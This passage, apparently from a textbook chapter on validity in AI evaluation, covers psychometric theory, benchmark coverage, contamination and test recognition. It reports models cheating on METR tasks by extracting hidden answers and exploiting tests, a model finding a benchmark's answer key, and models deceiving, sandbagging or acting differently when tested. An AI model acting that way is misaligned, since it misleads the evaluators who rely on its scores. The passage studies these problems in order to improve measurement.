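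A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. Researchers who respond by changing the theory have to test the new version on new data. Until they do, Cronbach and Meehl want users to treat the negative result as a reason not to rely on the test.

They also wanted to estimate how much of a score the construct explains. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower bound on creativity's share is 36%. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance. Schimmack complains in *The Validation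 Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed this advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

Conclusions drawn from the same test can differ in validity. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

### Validity as an overall judgement

Textbooks came to list content, criterion and construct validity as three separate types. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objects that this list is fragmented and leaves out the social consequences of using scores. In Messick's unified view, all validity is construct validity, and a test's content and its correlations with criteria are evidence about what its scores mean. Validity is then a single judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions based on a score. Messick (1990), in *Validity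 of Test Interpretation and Use*, calls validity "a matter of degree, not all or none", which new findings can raise or lower. The role Messick gives to consequences is controversial. If a developer describes a model as a legal reasoner, people may trust it with legal problems, and Messick would consider the effects of that trust when judging validity.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, also treat validity as one thing and tie it to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. They name five sources of evidence. Here is what each would involve for a human bar exam:

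- **Test content:** whether the questions cover the law that new lawyers need.
- **Response processes:** whether candidates apply legal rules to the facts or just spot cues in the wording.
- **Internal structure:** whether marks on different subjects relate to each other as the examiners expect.
- **Relations to other variables:** whether candidates with higher marks become better lawyers.
- **Consequences of testing:** what happens to candidates and clients when a state relies on the pass mark.

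A list of sources doesn't show where to start or which gaps matter most. Michael Kane's *argument-based approach* addresses this. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, describes it, whoever proposes an interpretation has to specify the chain of inferences from the score to the conclusion and gather evidence for each one. For the model, the chain might run from its marked answers to its expected mark on similar papers, then to its performance on legal work, then to a decision to let it work unsupervised. Excellent evidence for the first inference doesn't make up for a weak third one.

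### The causal account

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Under this definition, validity is a fact about the test whether or not anyone has evidence for it, and validation is the work of finding out whether the test is valid.

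Their best argument is that correlation is not measurement. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the example of a thunderstorm. The loudness of the thunder and the intensity of the lightning might correlate perfectly, because both depend on the electrical discharge and how far away it is, but a device that records the thunder doesn't measure the lightning. Correlations also depend on the sample. If a perfect metre stick measures a set of rods all the same length, its readings can't correlate with length, although every reading is correct.

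Borsboom also argues that psychology's networks of laws are too vague to define an attribute. If intelligence is just whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, many other attributes fit the description too. Cronbach and Meehl admitted the vagueness but expected it to shrink as researchers discovered more laws. However, Borsboom accepts that much of construct validity theory remains plausible once it requires the attribute to exist. Successful predictions are then evidence that a test is valid, but they are not what makes it valid.

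Borsboom argues that Messick's concept of validity covers every scientific, political and ethical question about a test, and so gives researchers no clear question to answer. On Borsboom's causal account, a test is either valid or not. Random error doesn't make it less valid, but does make its validity harder to detect, as the attenuation formula shows.

Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, asks how much of the variation in a test's scores an attribute must cause for the test to be a valid measure of it. No intelligence test would be valid if intelligence had to cause all of the variation, because motivation and mood also affect scores. But accepting any influence at all would make far too many instruments valid. For example, if intelligence slightly raises people's incomes, and people with higher incomes travel more, a survey of leisure travel would be a valid intelligence test.

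Defenders of Borsboom's definition can reply that the survey is valid but very poor, because validity and overall quality are separate properties. Larroulet Philippi sees little use for a label that can apply to very poor instruments. People use the word "valid" to approve instruments, but under that definition a critic would have to call a test biased but still valid.

Larroulet Philippi argues that validity depends on the purpose of the measurement. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale includes questions about sleep. Researchers may be able to use it to compare rates of depression in two regions, but in a drug trial, a sleeping pill could improve patients' scores without reducing their depression. This is a good objection to calling an instrument valid for every purpose. Correlation is still not enough for validity, though, because the problem in the trial is causal. The pill changes the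 scores through its effect on sleep rather than on depression. An evaluator therefore has to know both what causes the scores and how they will be used.

Theorists still disagree. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues defend another causal account in *Rethinking psychological measurement*. Like Borsboom, they restrict validity to measurement, while current guidelines also apply it to other interpretations of scores.

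### What the bar exam result supports

The table applies the three approaches to the four claims about the model. The middle column combines Messick, the *Standards* and Kane because all three call for evidence to support an interpretation or use.

| Claim | Network of laws | Evidence for an interpretation | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| It answers bar questions | Users accept the exam's syllabus as the definition of the task | Correct marking and a fair sample of questions | Little to test, because the claim is not about a hidden attribute |
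| It would pass next year's paper | Marks on past papers predict marks on later ones | The same, and a check that the model had not seen the past questions | Prediction can succeed without measurement |
| It reasons about law | An explicit theory of legal reasoning makes predictions that hold for models | How the model reaches its answers, and how its marks relate to other tests | Legal reasoning exists in models, and differences in it cause differences in marks |
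| It can do a lawyer's work | Marks predict the quality of legal work, or a well-tested theory connects the two | Support for every link, including the effects of mistakes on clients | A separate question from what the exam measures |

The first claim could be true even if the model had memorised the answers. The second requires the model's accuracy to generalize, because next year's questions will be new. The best check is to test the model on an exam paper that appeared after its training data ended. An evaluator with results from many models could also check whether marks on older papers predict marks on newer ones. If they do, the developer can defend the second claim without a theory of legal reasoning. But the prediction could fail if the examiners change the format, and an evaluator couldn't foresee that from the correlation.

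Supporting the third claim requires a theory of legal reasoning. If a model reasons about law, its answer should change when a fact that decides the case changes, but not when the parties' names change. Models' marks should also correlate more strongly with their marks on other tests of legal reasoning than with their marks on tests of recall. On the causal account, even if all these predictions held, they would only be evidence for the claim. It would still be false if models' marks differed only because some developers had included more exam-preparation material in the training data.

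Borsboom points out that intelligence tests measure differences between people, so the causal claim is that differences in intelligence produce differences in scores, not that one person's intelligence produced that person's score. By the same logic, a valid bar exam would show that one model is better at legal reasoning than another, but it wouldn't directly show that a particular model reasons, which is what the developer claims.

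The fourth claim is broad, but people can observe a lawyer's work. A firm could give the model real files under supervision and have experienced lawyers judge the results without knowing who produced them. The exam is a weak substitute for this trial. A human who passes usually also has a law degree and can interview a client, keep track of a case for months and ask a colleague for help. Examiners don't have to test those abilities because the candidates mostly have them or will learn them in practice. A model that passes the same exam may lack them.

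The accounts differ most on this last claim. For Messick, harm to clients is relevant to the validity of using the exam this way. For Borsboom, the exam could be a valid test of legal reasoning and still be a poor basis for hiring. A law firm that considers the harm would reach the same decision under either account. But a buyer who hears "valid" in Borsboom's sense may not go on to check for harm, and one who hears "invalid" in Messick's sense can't tell whether the test measures the wrong thing or the firm misused a good test.

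### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues turn validity theory into a procedure for AI evaluation. An evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, then states the claim explicitly, and then finds or designs evidence and judges whether it is enough. The evaluator also checks whether the benchmark measured the object of the claim or something else. If it measured something else, the inference may be direct or may pass through a construct, such as mathematical reasoning in the Olympiad example.

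What the benchmark measured and what the claim is about determine which of five forms of validity need the most work. *Content validity* concerns how well the test covers what it is meant to measure, and *external validity* concerns whether results hold in other settings. Evaluators always have to check both. *Criterion validity* matters most when the benchmark measured one observable thing and the claim is about another. *Construct validity* is essential for claims about constructs. The scores should have the internal structure that the construct implies, correlate with other measures of the same construct, and not correlate with measures of unrelated ones. *Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using the scores. Unlike the five sources of validity evidence in the *Standards*, this list includes external validity and has no separate entry for how the test taker reaches an answer.

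The team's main example is the science benchmark GPQA. The narrowest claim is that a model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA measures this accuracy directly, so the main concerns are whether the questions cover these fields well and whether the result holds in other settings. Experts wrote the questions, but the set may leave out some subfields, and the evidence lacks a comparison with other science tests and formats.

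A broader claim, that the model can answer scientific questions in general, needs criterion validity. The team found no evidence that GPQA scores predict later performance, and they suggest comparing the scores with results on real graduate exams. The broadest claim, that the model has general reasoning ability, needs all five forms of validity. The evaluator would have to separate reasoning from memorised knowledge, perhaps with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for common sources of variation behind many scores.

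In this example, the team is too generous in counting the accuracy of human experts on GPQA as strong support for criterion validity. A claim about models needs evidence that models with higher scores are better at science, and the experts' accuracy shows only that trained people can answer the questions.

The procedure follows Lissitz and Samuelsen (2007), who object to Messick's practice of putting everything under construct validity. They argue that a test can be valid for predicting an outcome even if nobody agrees on what construct it measures. This is useful for AI, where constructs are often disputed. A developer could support the claim about next year's bar paper now and leave the argument about legal reasoning for later.

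A decision also depends on how much harm a mistake could cause. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that stakeholders agree on the risk they will accept before they weigh the evidence. The same evidence about reasoning might be enough for a puzzle game but far too little for medical triage. The procedure still relies on judgement, and they describe their own ratings as subjective. Claims about constructs also need a nomological network, and they say AI research doesn't yet have an explicit one. The procedure can therefore identify what evidence is missing for the claim "it reasons about law", but it can't supply that evidence.

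### Different causes can produce the same scores

A chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab combines the two traditions, using Borsboom's causal standard to define validity and Messick's gathering of evidence to establish it. Its hypothetical example is a coding benchmark with problems copied from a popular tutorial site. The scores are reproducible, and rankings hardly change between runs. But the top models are exactly those whose training data included the site, and memorisation explains the differences in score between models.

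A simple equation shows why the scores cannot reveal this problem. Using the notation from the discussion of reliability, the score of model $m$ on item $i$ is

$$Y_{mi}=\lambda_i\theta_m+\gamma_i N_m+z_{mi}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the ability that the benchmark should measure, $N_m$ is an irrelevant cause such as exposure to the tutorial site, and $z_{mi}$ is specific to the item. The weights $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma_i$ show how strongly the item depends on the ability and on the irrelevant cause. Because $N_m$ affects many items at once, adding more items of the same kind doesn't average it out. If evaluators can observe the irrelevant cause, they can often control for it, for example by randomising the order of answer options. If they can't observe it, a single benchmark does not let them separate it from ability.

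The problem remains even when every item measures something relevant. The chapter compares two theories that can fit the same data on four items equally well. For example, a bar exam might have two essays on contracts and two on torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). Across many models, marks on two essays in the same subject correlate 0.64, and marks on essays in different subjects correlate 0.32.

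One theory is that models have two separate but related abilities. Each ability has a weight of 0.8 on its own two essays, and the abilities correlate 0.5. The predicted correlations, first within a subject and then between subjects, are

$$0.8\times0.8=0.64 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times0.5\times0.8=0.32$$

The other theory is that one general ability affects all four essays, while a separate factor for each subject affects only its own two. If every weight is $\sqrt{0.32}$, or about 0.57, and the factors are unrelated, the predicted correlations are

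$$0.32+0.32=0.64 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.32$$

The two theories predict the same correlations, so testing more models would estimate those correlations more precisely but would not favour either theory. Statisticians say that the structure is *not identifiable* from these data. The data also don't show what the general factor is. It might be legal reasoning, or the amount of exam-preparation text in each model's training data. Correlations can still rule out some theories. For instance, if marks in different subjects didn't correlate at all, it would be hard to defend the theory that a general ability raises marks on every essay.

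To choose between the remaining theories, an evaluator needs information from outside the scores. AI developers can get it by changing a model's training to intervene on the causes of an ability, which psychologists mostly cannot do. Cronbach and Meehl reasoned that a test works as intended if coaching improves both a pupil's score and the pupil's schoolwork, but is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves only the score. A developer could similarly train a copy of the model on past bar papers. If its marks rise but its advice on unfamiliar cases gets no better, the marks partly reflect exam practice. The Stanford chapter warns that interventions that change one ability and hold everything else constant are rare.

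Like the causal definition, the combined approach doesn't specify how much causation is enough. In the imagined coding benchmark, memorisation explains the differences in scores, so validity is easy to judge. In a real benchmark, ability and memorisation probably both contribute, and the evaluator has to decide how much memorisation is too much for the claim being made. A little memorisation may not matter for a rough ranking, but it could invalidate a claim that a model can solve new problems.

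### Do human constructs apply to language models?

All of this assumes that a model has something for the test to measure. Cronbach and Meehl defined constructs as attributes of people, and researchers collected the validity evidence for human tests from people. If nothing in a language model corresponds to legal reasoning or intelligence, then on the causal account a human test of that attribute cannot be valid for the model, whatever the scores are.

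Psychologists are careful about applying a test to a new population. Larroulet Philippi notes that they don't assume a scale validated in France is valid in Chile, even with a good translation. An intelligence test may fail completely with people who can't read it, just as a mercury thermometer stops working below mercury's freezing point. Language models differ from law graduates much more than Chileans differ from the French. Examiners also take human limits for granted. No candidate can memorise every published bar question, so a good mark is decent evidence that the candidate can apply the law. The same mark from a model is weaker evidence, because its training data may include most of those questions.

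For a narrow and stable use, test scores can be useful without a claim about the construct they measure. If bar exam marks predict how often lawyers accept a model's drafts, a firm can use the marks to predict acceptance without deciding whether the model reasons. But Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that people who use tests often have to make predictions about situations that nobody has studied. For those, they need some idea of why the scores predict anything.

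Another answer is to rebuild the network with evidence from models. The result might share a name with a human construct but obey different laws, or it could even turn out to be the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, although they measure the two in different ways, because one theory connects them. Nobody has yet developed a comparable theory for reasoning in people and models. Salaudeen and colleagues use a diagram of human intelligence from the Wechsler test as an example of a network, and caution that its structure may not carry over to artificial general intelligence.

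A realist in Borsboom's tradition can also treat the existence of the construct as an empirical question. The realist need only claim that AI models differ in some attribute and that these differences cause the differences in their marks, not that the models think like lawyers. Training experiments could test this, but the good fit of item response models to benchmark data cannot settle it.

Under this objection, researchers can still give human exams to models, but they can't reuse the evidence that came with those exams, including the pass mark. Examiners choose that mark to identify law graduates who are competent enough to start practising. Researchers would have to test models to find out what the mark predicts for a model.

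## Evidence from test items and scoring

Evaluators can learn a lot about a benchmark's validity as soon as it exists, without a second benchmark or a record of real outcomes. They can check whether the items cover the construct, which the *Standards* call evidence from test content. They can study how a model reaches its answers, which is evidence from response processes. They can also check whether the scoring rule gives credit for the construct or for something else.

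### What the items cover

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems that its creators present as a probe of informal reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but they are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning. The creators say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a total score can't show which of the two a model lacks. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it requires.

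The problems also require arithmetic, so a model that reasons correctly but multiplies badly loses marks. This is construct-irrelevant variance, because the test is meant to measure reasoning, not arithmetic. GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator, but other evaluators may not, and scores can differ for that reason alone. If models could answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 − 5, the scoring script could do the arithmetic. Output formats cause a similar problem. About a fifth of the benchmarks Bean's team reviewed require a structured format such as JSON, and a model that knows the answer may fail because it misplaces a bracket. Evaluators can test the format separately or allow retries.

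Construct underrepresentation is the opposite fault, in which a test covers too little of what it is meant to measure. AIME is an American mathematics contest that students sit without a calculator, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark built from AIME problems therefore provides little evidence of how well language models calculate with larger numbers, which they struggle to do. This gap is serious if the claim is about a model working without tools, but small if it is about a model that can run code.

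Changing a test to cover more of the skill it is meant to measure can also make its scores depend more on other skills. For example, adding word problems to a set of bare equations covers more of mathematical reasoning, but it also makes the score depend more on reading.

Coverage also depends on how the benchmark's creators chose the items. In Bean's review, 12.3% of benchmarks took items only from readily available sources, and 17.1% drew at least some at random from a defined range of tasks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite a 2021 finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers were reused from other domains. A dataset built for another purpose may still cover the new construct, but only by chance unless somebody checks.

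### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues collected papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search found 2,189 candidates, which GPT-4o mini narrowed to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each one.

They found that 78.2% of the papers define the phenomenon they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers usually can't tell whether a gap between two models is larger than the error. By a generous count, 53.4% offer evidence of construct validity, which includes authors' suggestions that their design captures users' intentions better.

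Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers. Bean's team measured their agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of papers on which the two agreed and $k$ is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than if both had picked answers at random with equal probability. The mean over 30 questions was 0.524, but it varied greatly from question to question.

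| Question about the paper | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does scoring need more than the model's outputs? | 95% | 0.902 |
| Do the claims fit the definition? | 93% | 0.854 |
| Is the definition contested? | 49% | 0.317 |
| Do the authors assess the benchmark's validity? | 54% | 0.305 |
| Does the task resemble real use? | 32% | 0.146 |
| Do the authors define the phenomenon? | 54% | 0.073 |

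Reviewers agreed on a technical fact about scoring but often disagreed on the questions closest to validity. They agreed less often than chance would predict on whether a paper contains a definition, although the sample is small. Two people who each answered "yes" at random for 78% of papers would agree about 66% of the time.

Some of the high values also overstate how far reviewers agreed beyond chance. When asked whether the claims fitted the definition, reviewers answered "yes" 435 times out of 453. Two people who each said "yes" that often at random would agree on about 92% of papers, and the reviewers agreed on 93%. The kappa is still 0.854 because its formula assumes that people answering at random would say "no" as often as "yes".

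A validity checklist is itself a measurement instrument, so its results depend on how consistently reviewers apply it. If their disagreements are random, they partly average out over 445 papers, and the general findings of weak definitions and rare statistical testing still hold. But if some reviewers accept a one-line description as a definition and others don't, the 78.2% figure depends on who reviewed which paper. For a single benchmark, a checklist completed by one person is weak evidence of validity. The checklist is more useful when the benchmark's creators answer its questions in writing and give reasons that others can dispute. Bean and colleagues recommend publishing it this way, with an explanation for each item skipped.

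The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It can't show whether practice has improved since then, or whether newer benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 have the same weaknesses.

### What the scoring rule rewards

A benchmark with good items can still score answers incorrectly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that one scoring option in a widely used harness gave the reference solutions to MATH, a collection of competition problems, only about 70% when they should have received full marks. They worked with the harness's developers to correct the error, and the reference solutions then scored 100%. Any evaluator can easily score the reference answers as a test, but this only catches scripts that reject correct answers. It would not reveal errors in the answer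 key, which experts find by auditing items.

Harder cases arise when the script works as intended but people disagree about what should count as success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a human would need, not the model's running time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden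 tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the figure would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How often the model completes tasks within the rules |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success within the rules when the model doesn't cheat |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Ability to get a passing result by any means |

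METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This suits a company that wants usable work, since it has no use for code that only passes the tests by cheating. As a measure of ability, the result may be too low, because Sol gets no credit for tasks it cheated on but could have solved honestly. It may also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the figure reflects both the model's ability and its tendency to cheat in this setup.

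Discarding the cheating attempts changes which tasks count. If Sol cheats mainly on tasks that it can't solve honestly, this rule removes its likely failures and inflates the estimate. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this strong, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures skill at getting past the tests, which might interest a security team. But the result depends on how many loopholes the test environment has, and the resulting estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

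For these reasons, METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The choice of rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A figure of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR concluded that Sol is not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

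### Training on test items

If a model has trained on a benchmark's items, which researchers call *contamination*, it may answer them from memory. The clearest evidence of how much contamination raises scores comes from experiments that contaminate models on purpose. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reanalyses results from small Llama 2 models that other researchers had trained on test items. It measures the gap between each model's accuracy on the original items and its accuracy on paraphrases, then subtracts the same gap for an uncontaminated model. By this measure, training on the test set added about 19 percentage points on average. Two control models trained only on the legitimate training data showed no gain.

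*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that contamination raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters by 10.8 points, from 42.5% to 53.3%. The contaminated model trained on three copies of six benchmarks and 10,000 clean examples, while the comparison model trained on 15,000 clean examples. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%. In this case, contamination took much less training than the larger clean dataset but raised the average less.

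Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the score gain from training on test items persists when the items are reworded. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models from scratch on data that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed near the baseline with ten copies or fewer and rose sharply at around 100. The gain disappeared when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. But their largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than current frontier models.

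Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found that training models on facts needed to answer test tasks raised their accuracy even when the tasks were later changed. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and the correct one depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could not work out from the task. Singh trained one copy of each model on the facts for half of the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half. Accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose facts the copy had seen. The gain was almost the same on paraphrased tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the structure of the database or programming interface.

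These results are compatible because Schaeffer's models had memorised the text of particular solutions, which no longer helped when the problem changed, while Singh's models had learned a fact that answers every version of the question. An evaluator who compares original items with paraphrases will therefore catch memorised solutions but can miss leaked facts. However, Singh's figures don't show how much leakage would raise scores on an ordinary benchmark, because a skilled model can solve many ordinary items without having seen them.

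Contamination can raise scores without changing how models rank, as when it benefits every model equally. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, once with the original items and once with paraphrases. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation, the ranking changed meaningfully only when contamination gave some models an extra advantage of about 16 points, several times the typical amount among these models. However, the models come from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5.

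*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four newer base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and the reference answer, neither of which was in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of the coding benchmark HumanEval, including one problem's misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced under 1% of GSM8K and 9% of HumanEval.

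The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This adjustment overcorrects for the items it detects, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100 to 3.7, which surely understates its coding ability. The method can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with stricter tests, but its measured leakage rate for ERNIE is only 6%, presumably because the reference solutions differ and the match has to be exact.

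ERNIE's fall to last place is consistent with Xiao and Cheng's expectation that rankings change when one model is much more contaminated than the rest. But marking leaked items wrong exaggerates the change, and comparing the models on paraphrased items would give a fairer estimate.

Evidence about closed frontier models is less direct, because outsiders can't inspect their training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated". Its problems come from public code repositories, and every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or specific details of the problem for some tasks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked models to guess the exact wording of a hidden wrong answer option, which is very hard to deduce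 from the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. But contamination varies between benchmarks. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, gave three frontier models the first 35% of each question and asked them to continue it. The results provided no strong evidence of memorisation, even when the models were given the exam's name and year as a hint.

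Agents can also learn a benchmark's hidden rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. This case alone is weak evidence, because a model might know typical ranges from music textbooks. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also mentioned apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An LLM judge identified these cases, so the counts may contain mistakes.

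Kimi K3.1 Pro also did worse when the requirements of familiar coding tasks changed, falling from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of that drop may be because the new versions are harder. To separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having seen the original tasks, the researchers would need to test a model that they knew had not seen them.

### Recognising a test

An evaluator usually tests a model to find out how it will behave in use. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may describe only its behaviour in tests. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap as

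$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

where $P_T$ is the average rate of some behaviour in test-like settings and $P_D$ is the rate in settings that resemble real use. In their hypothetical example, a model deceives its users in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If the gap is −20 points, the true rate in use is 25% and the claim is false.

More items or repeated runs would only make the estimate of 5% more precise. Adding realistic settings to the test doesn't help either if the evaluator reports only the overall average. If half the items look like real use, a model that is safe only on the other half has the same average as a model that is safe half the time on both kinds.

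When a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect on the evidence depends on the claim. If the model writes a working exploit during a test, it can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. Claims about how often it does something are weaker, and a harmful behaviour that seems rare in tests may in fact be common. Failing a test is also poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, since models can be made to underperform on purpose, as in research noted by Eriksson and colleagues.

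Recognizing a test can also raise a model's capability score. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. During one run, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the style of the questions that it was taking a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. The answer was correct, but BrowseComp was designed to measure a different response process.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite Anthropic research that found signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. This suggests that recognition is common in tests, but not that it changes the answers. OpenAI and Apollo Research provide better evidence of an effect on behaviour. A model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they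 introduced reasoning about being tested.

The effect varies between models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Because the two announcements differed by only one percentage point on average, the drop under the grader prompt is not enough to show that models behave better when observed, although some individual models reacted strongly to one framing or another.

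These results also depended on the scoring rule. Of the 140 comparisons between a framing and the original request, 21 were statistically significant when responses were scored by an LLM judge, but only one was when they were scored by a keyword search for refusals.

Models that seem to recognize tests may be reacting to format. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to tell test transcripts from real ones and measured the chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. The team then used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test requests looked casual. The best score fell to 0.622, and several previously strong models dropped to about chance.

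If users' requests look different from benchmark items, a model that responds to format creates a validity problem even when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. The evaluator can fix this by rewriting the items to look like real requests. If the model detects tests by their content, changing the format isn't enough, and the evaluator has to compare the model's behaviour on the same tasks in test-like and realistic settings. Some tasks, such as competition problems, have no realistic setting, and for these Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the size of the difference in behaviour undetermined.

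## Evidence from other tests and real outcomes

An evaluator needs evidence from outside a benchmark to know whether its scores are related to anything else. This evidence can come from other tests or from what happens when people use the models, and the *Standards* call it evidence from relations to other variables. Checking the benchmark's items, answer key and contamination does not provide it.

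### One construct in two formats

Two tests of the same construct should rank models in a similar order (*convergent validity*), and tests of different constructs should agree less (*discriminant validity*). In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that two tests can also agree because they share a method, such as multiple choice. They proposed measuring each of several constructs with several methods and putting all the correlations in a *multitrait-multimethod table*.

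Suppose many models take four tests, which cover mathematics and law in both multiple-choice and written form. Each score depends on ability in the subject with a weight of 0.8, on skill with the format with a weight of 0.4, and on random error. The two abilities correlate 0.5, and the format skills are unrelated to each other and to the abilities. If every variable has a variance of 1, the correlations are

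- $0.8^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.80$ for the same test taken twice, which is its reliability
- $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for the same subject in different formats
- $0.8^2 \times 0.5 + 0.4^2 = 0.48$ for different subjects in the same format
- $0.8^2 \times 0.5 = 0.32$ for different subjects in different formats.

| | Maths, multiple choice | Law, multiple choice | Maths, written | Law, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | 0.80 | | | |
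| Law, multiple choice | 0.48 | 0.80 | | |
| Maths, written | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.80 | |
| Law, written | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study that uses the method, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria for reading such a table. The reliabilities on the diagonal should be the highest values. Tests of the same construct in different formats (0.64 here) should correlate more highly than tests of different constructs, whether those tests differ in format (0.32) or share one (0.48). These tests meet all the criteria.

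If we swap the weights, so that format skill counts for 0.8 and ability for 0.4, every test still has a reliability of 0.80, but the two mathematics tests correlate only 0.16, while the two multiple-choice tests correlate 0.72. Comparison with the written tests shows that the 0.72 mostly reflects skill at multiple choice. An evaluator who had only the multiple-choice tests might take it as evidence of a strong general ability.

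### Comparing 56 benchmarks

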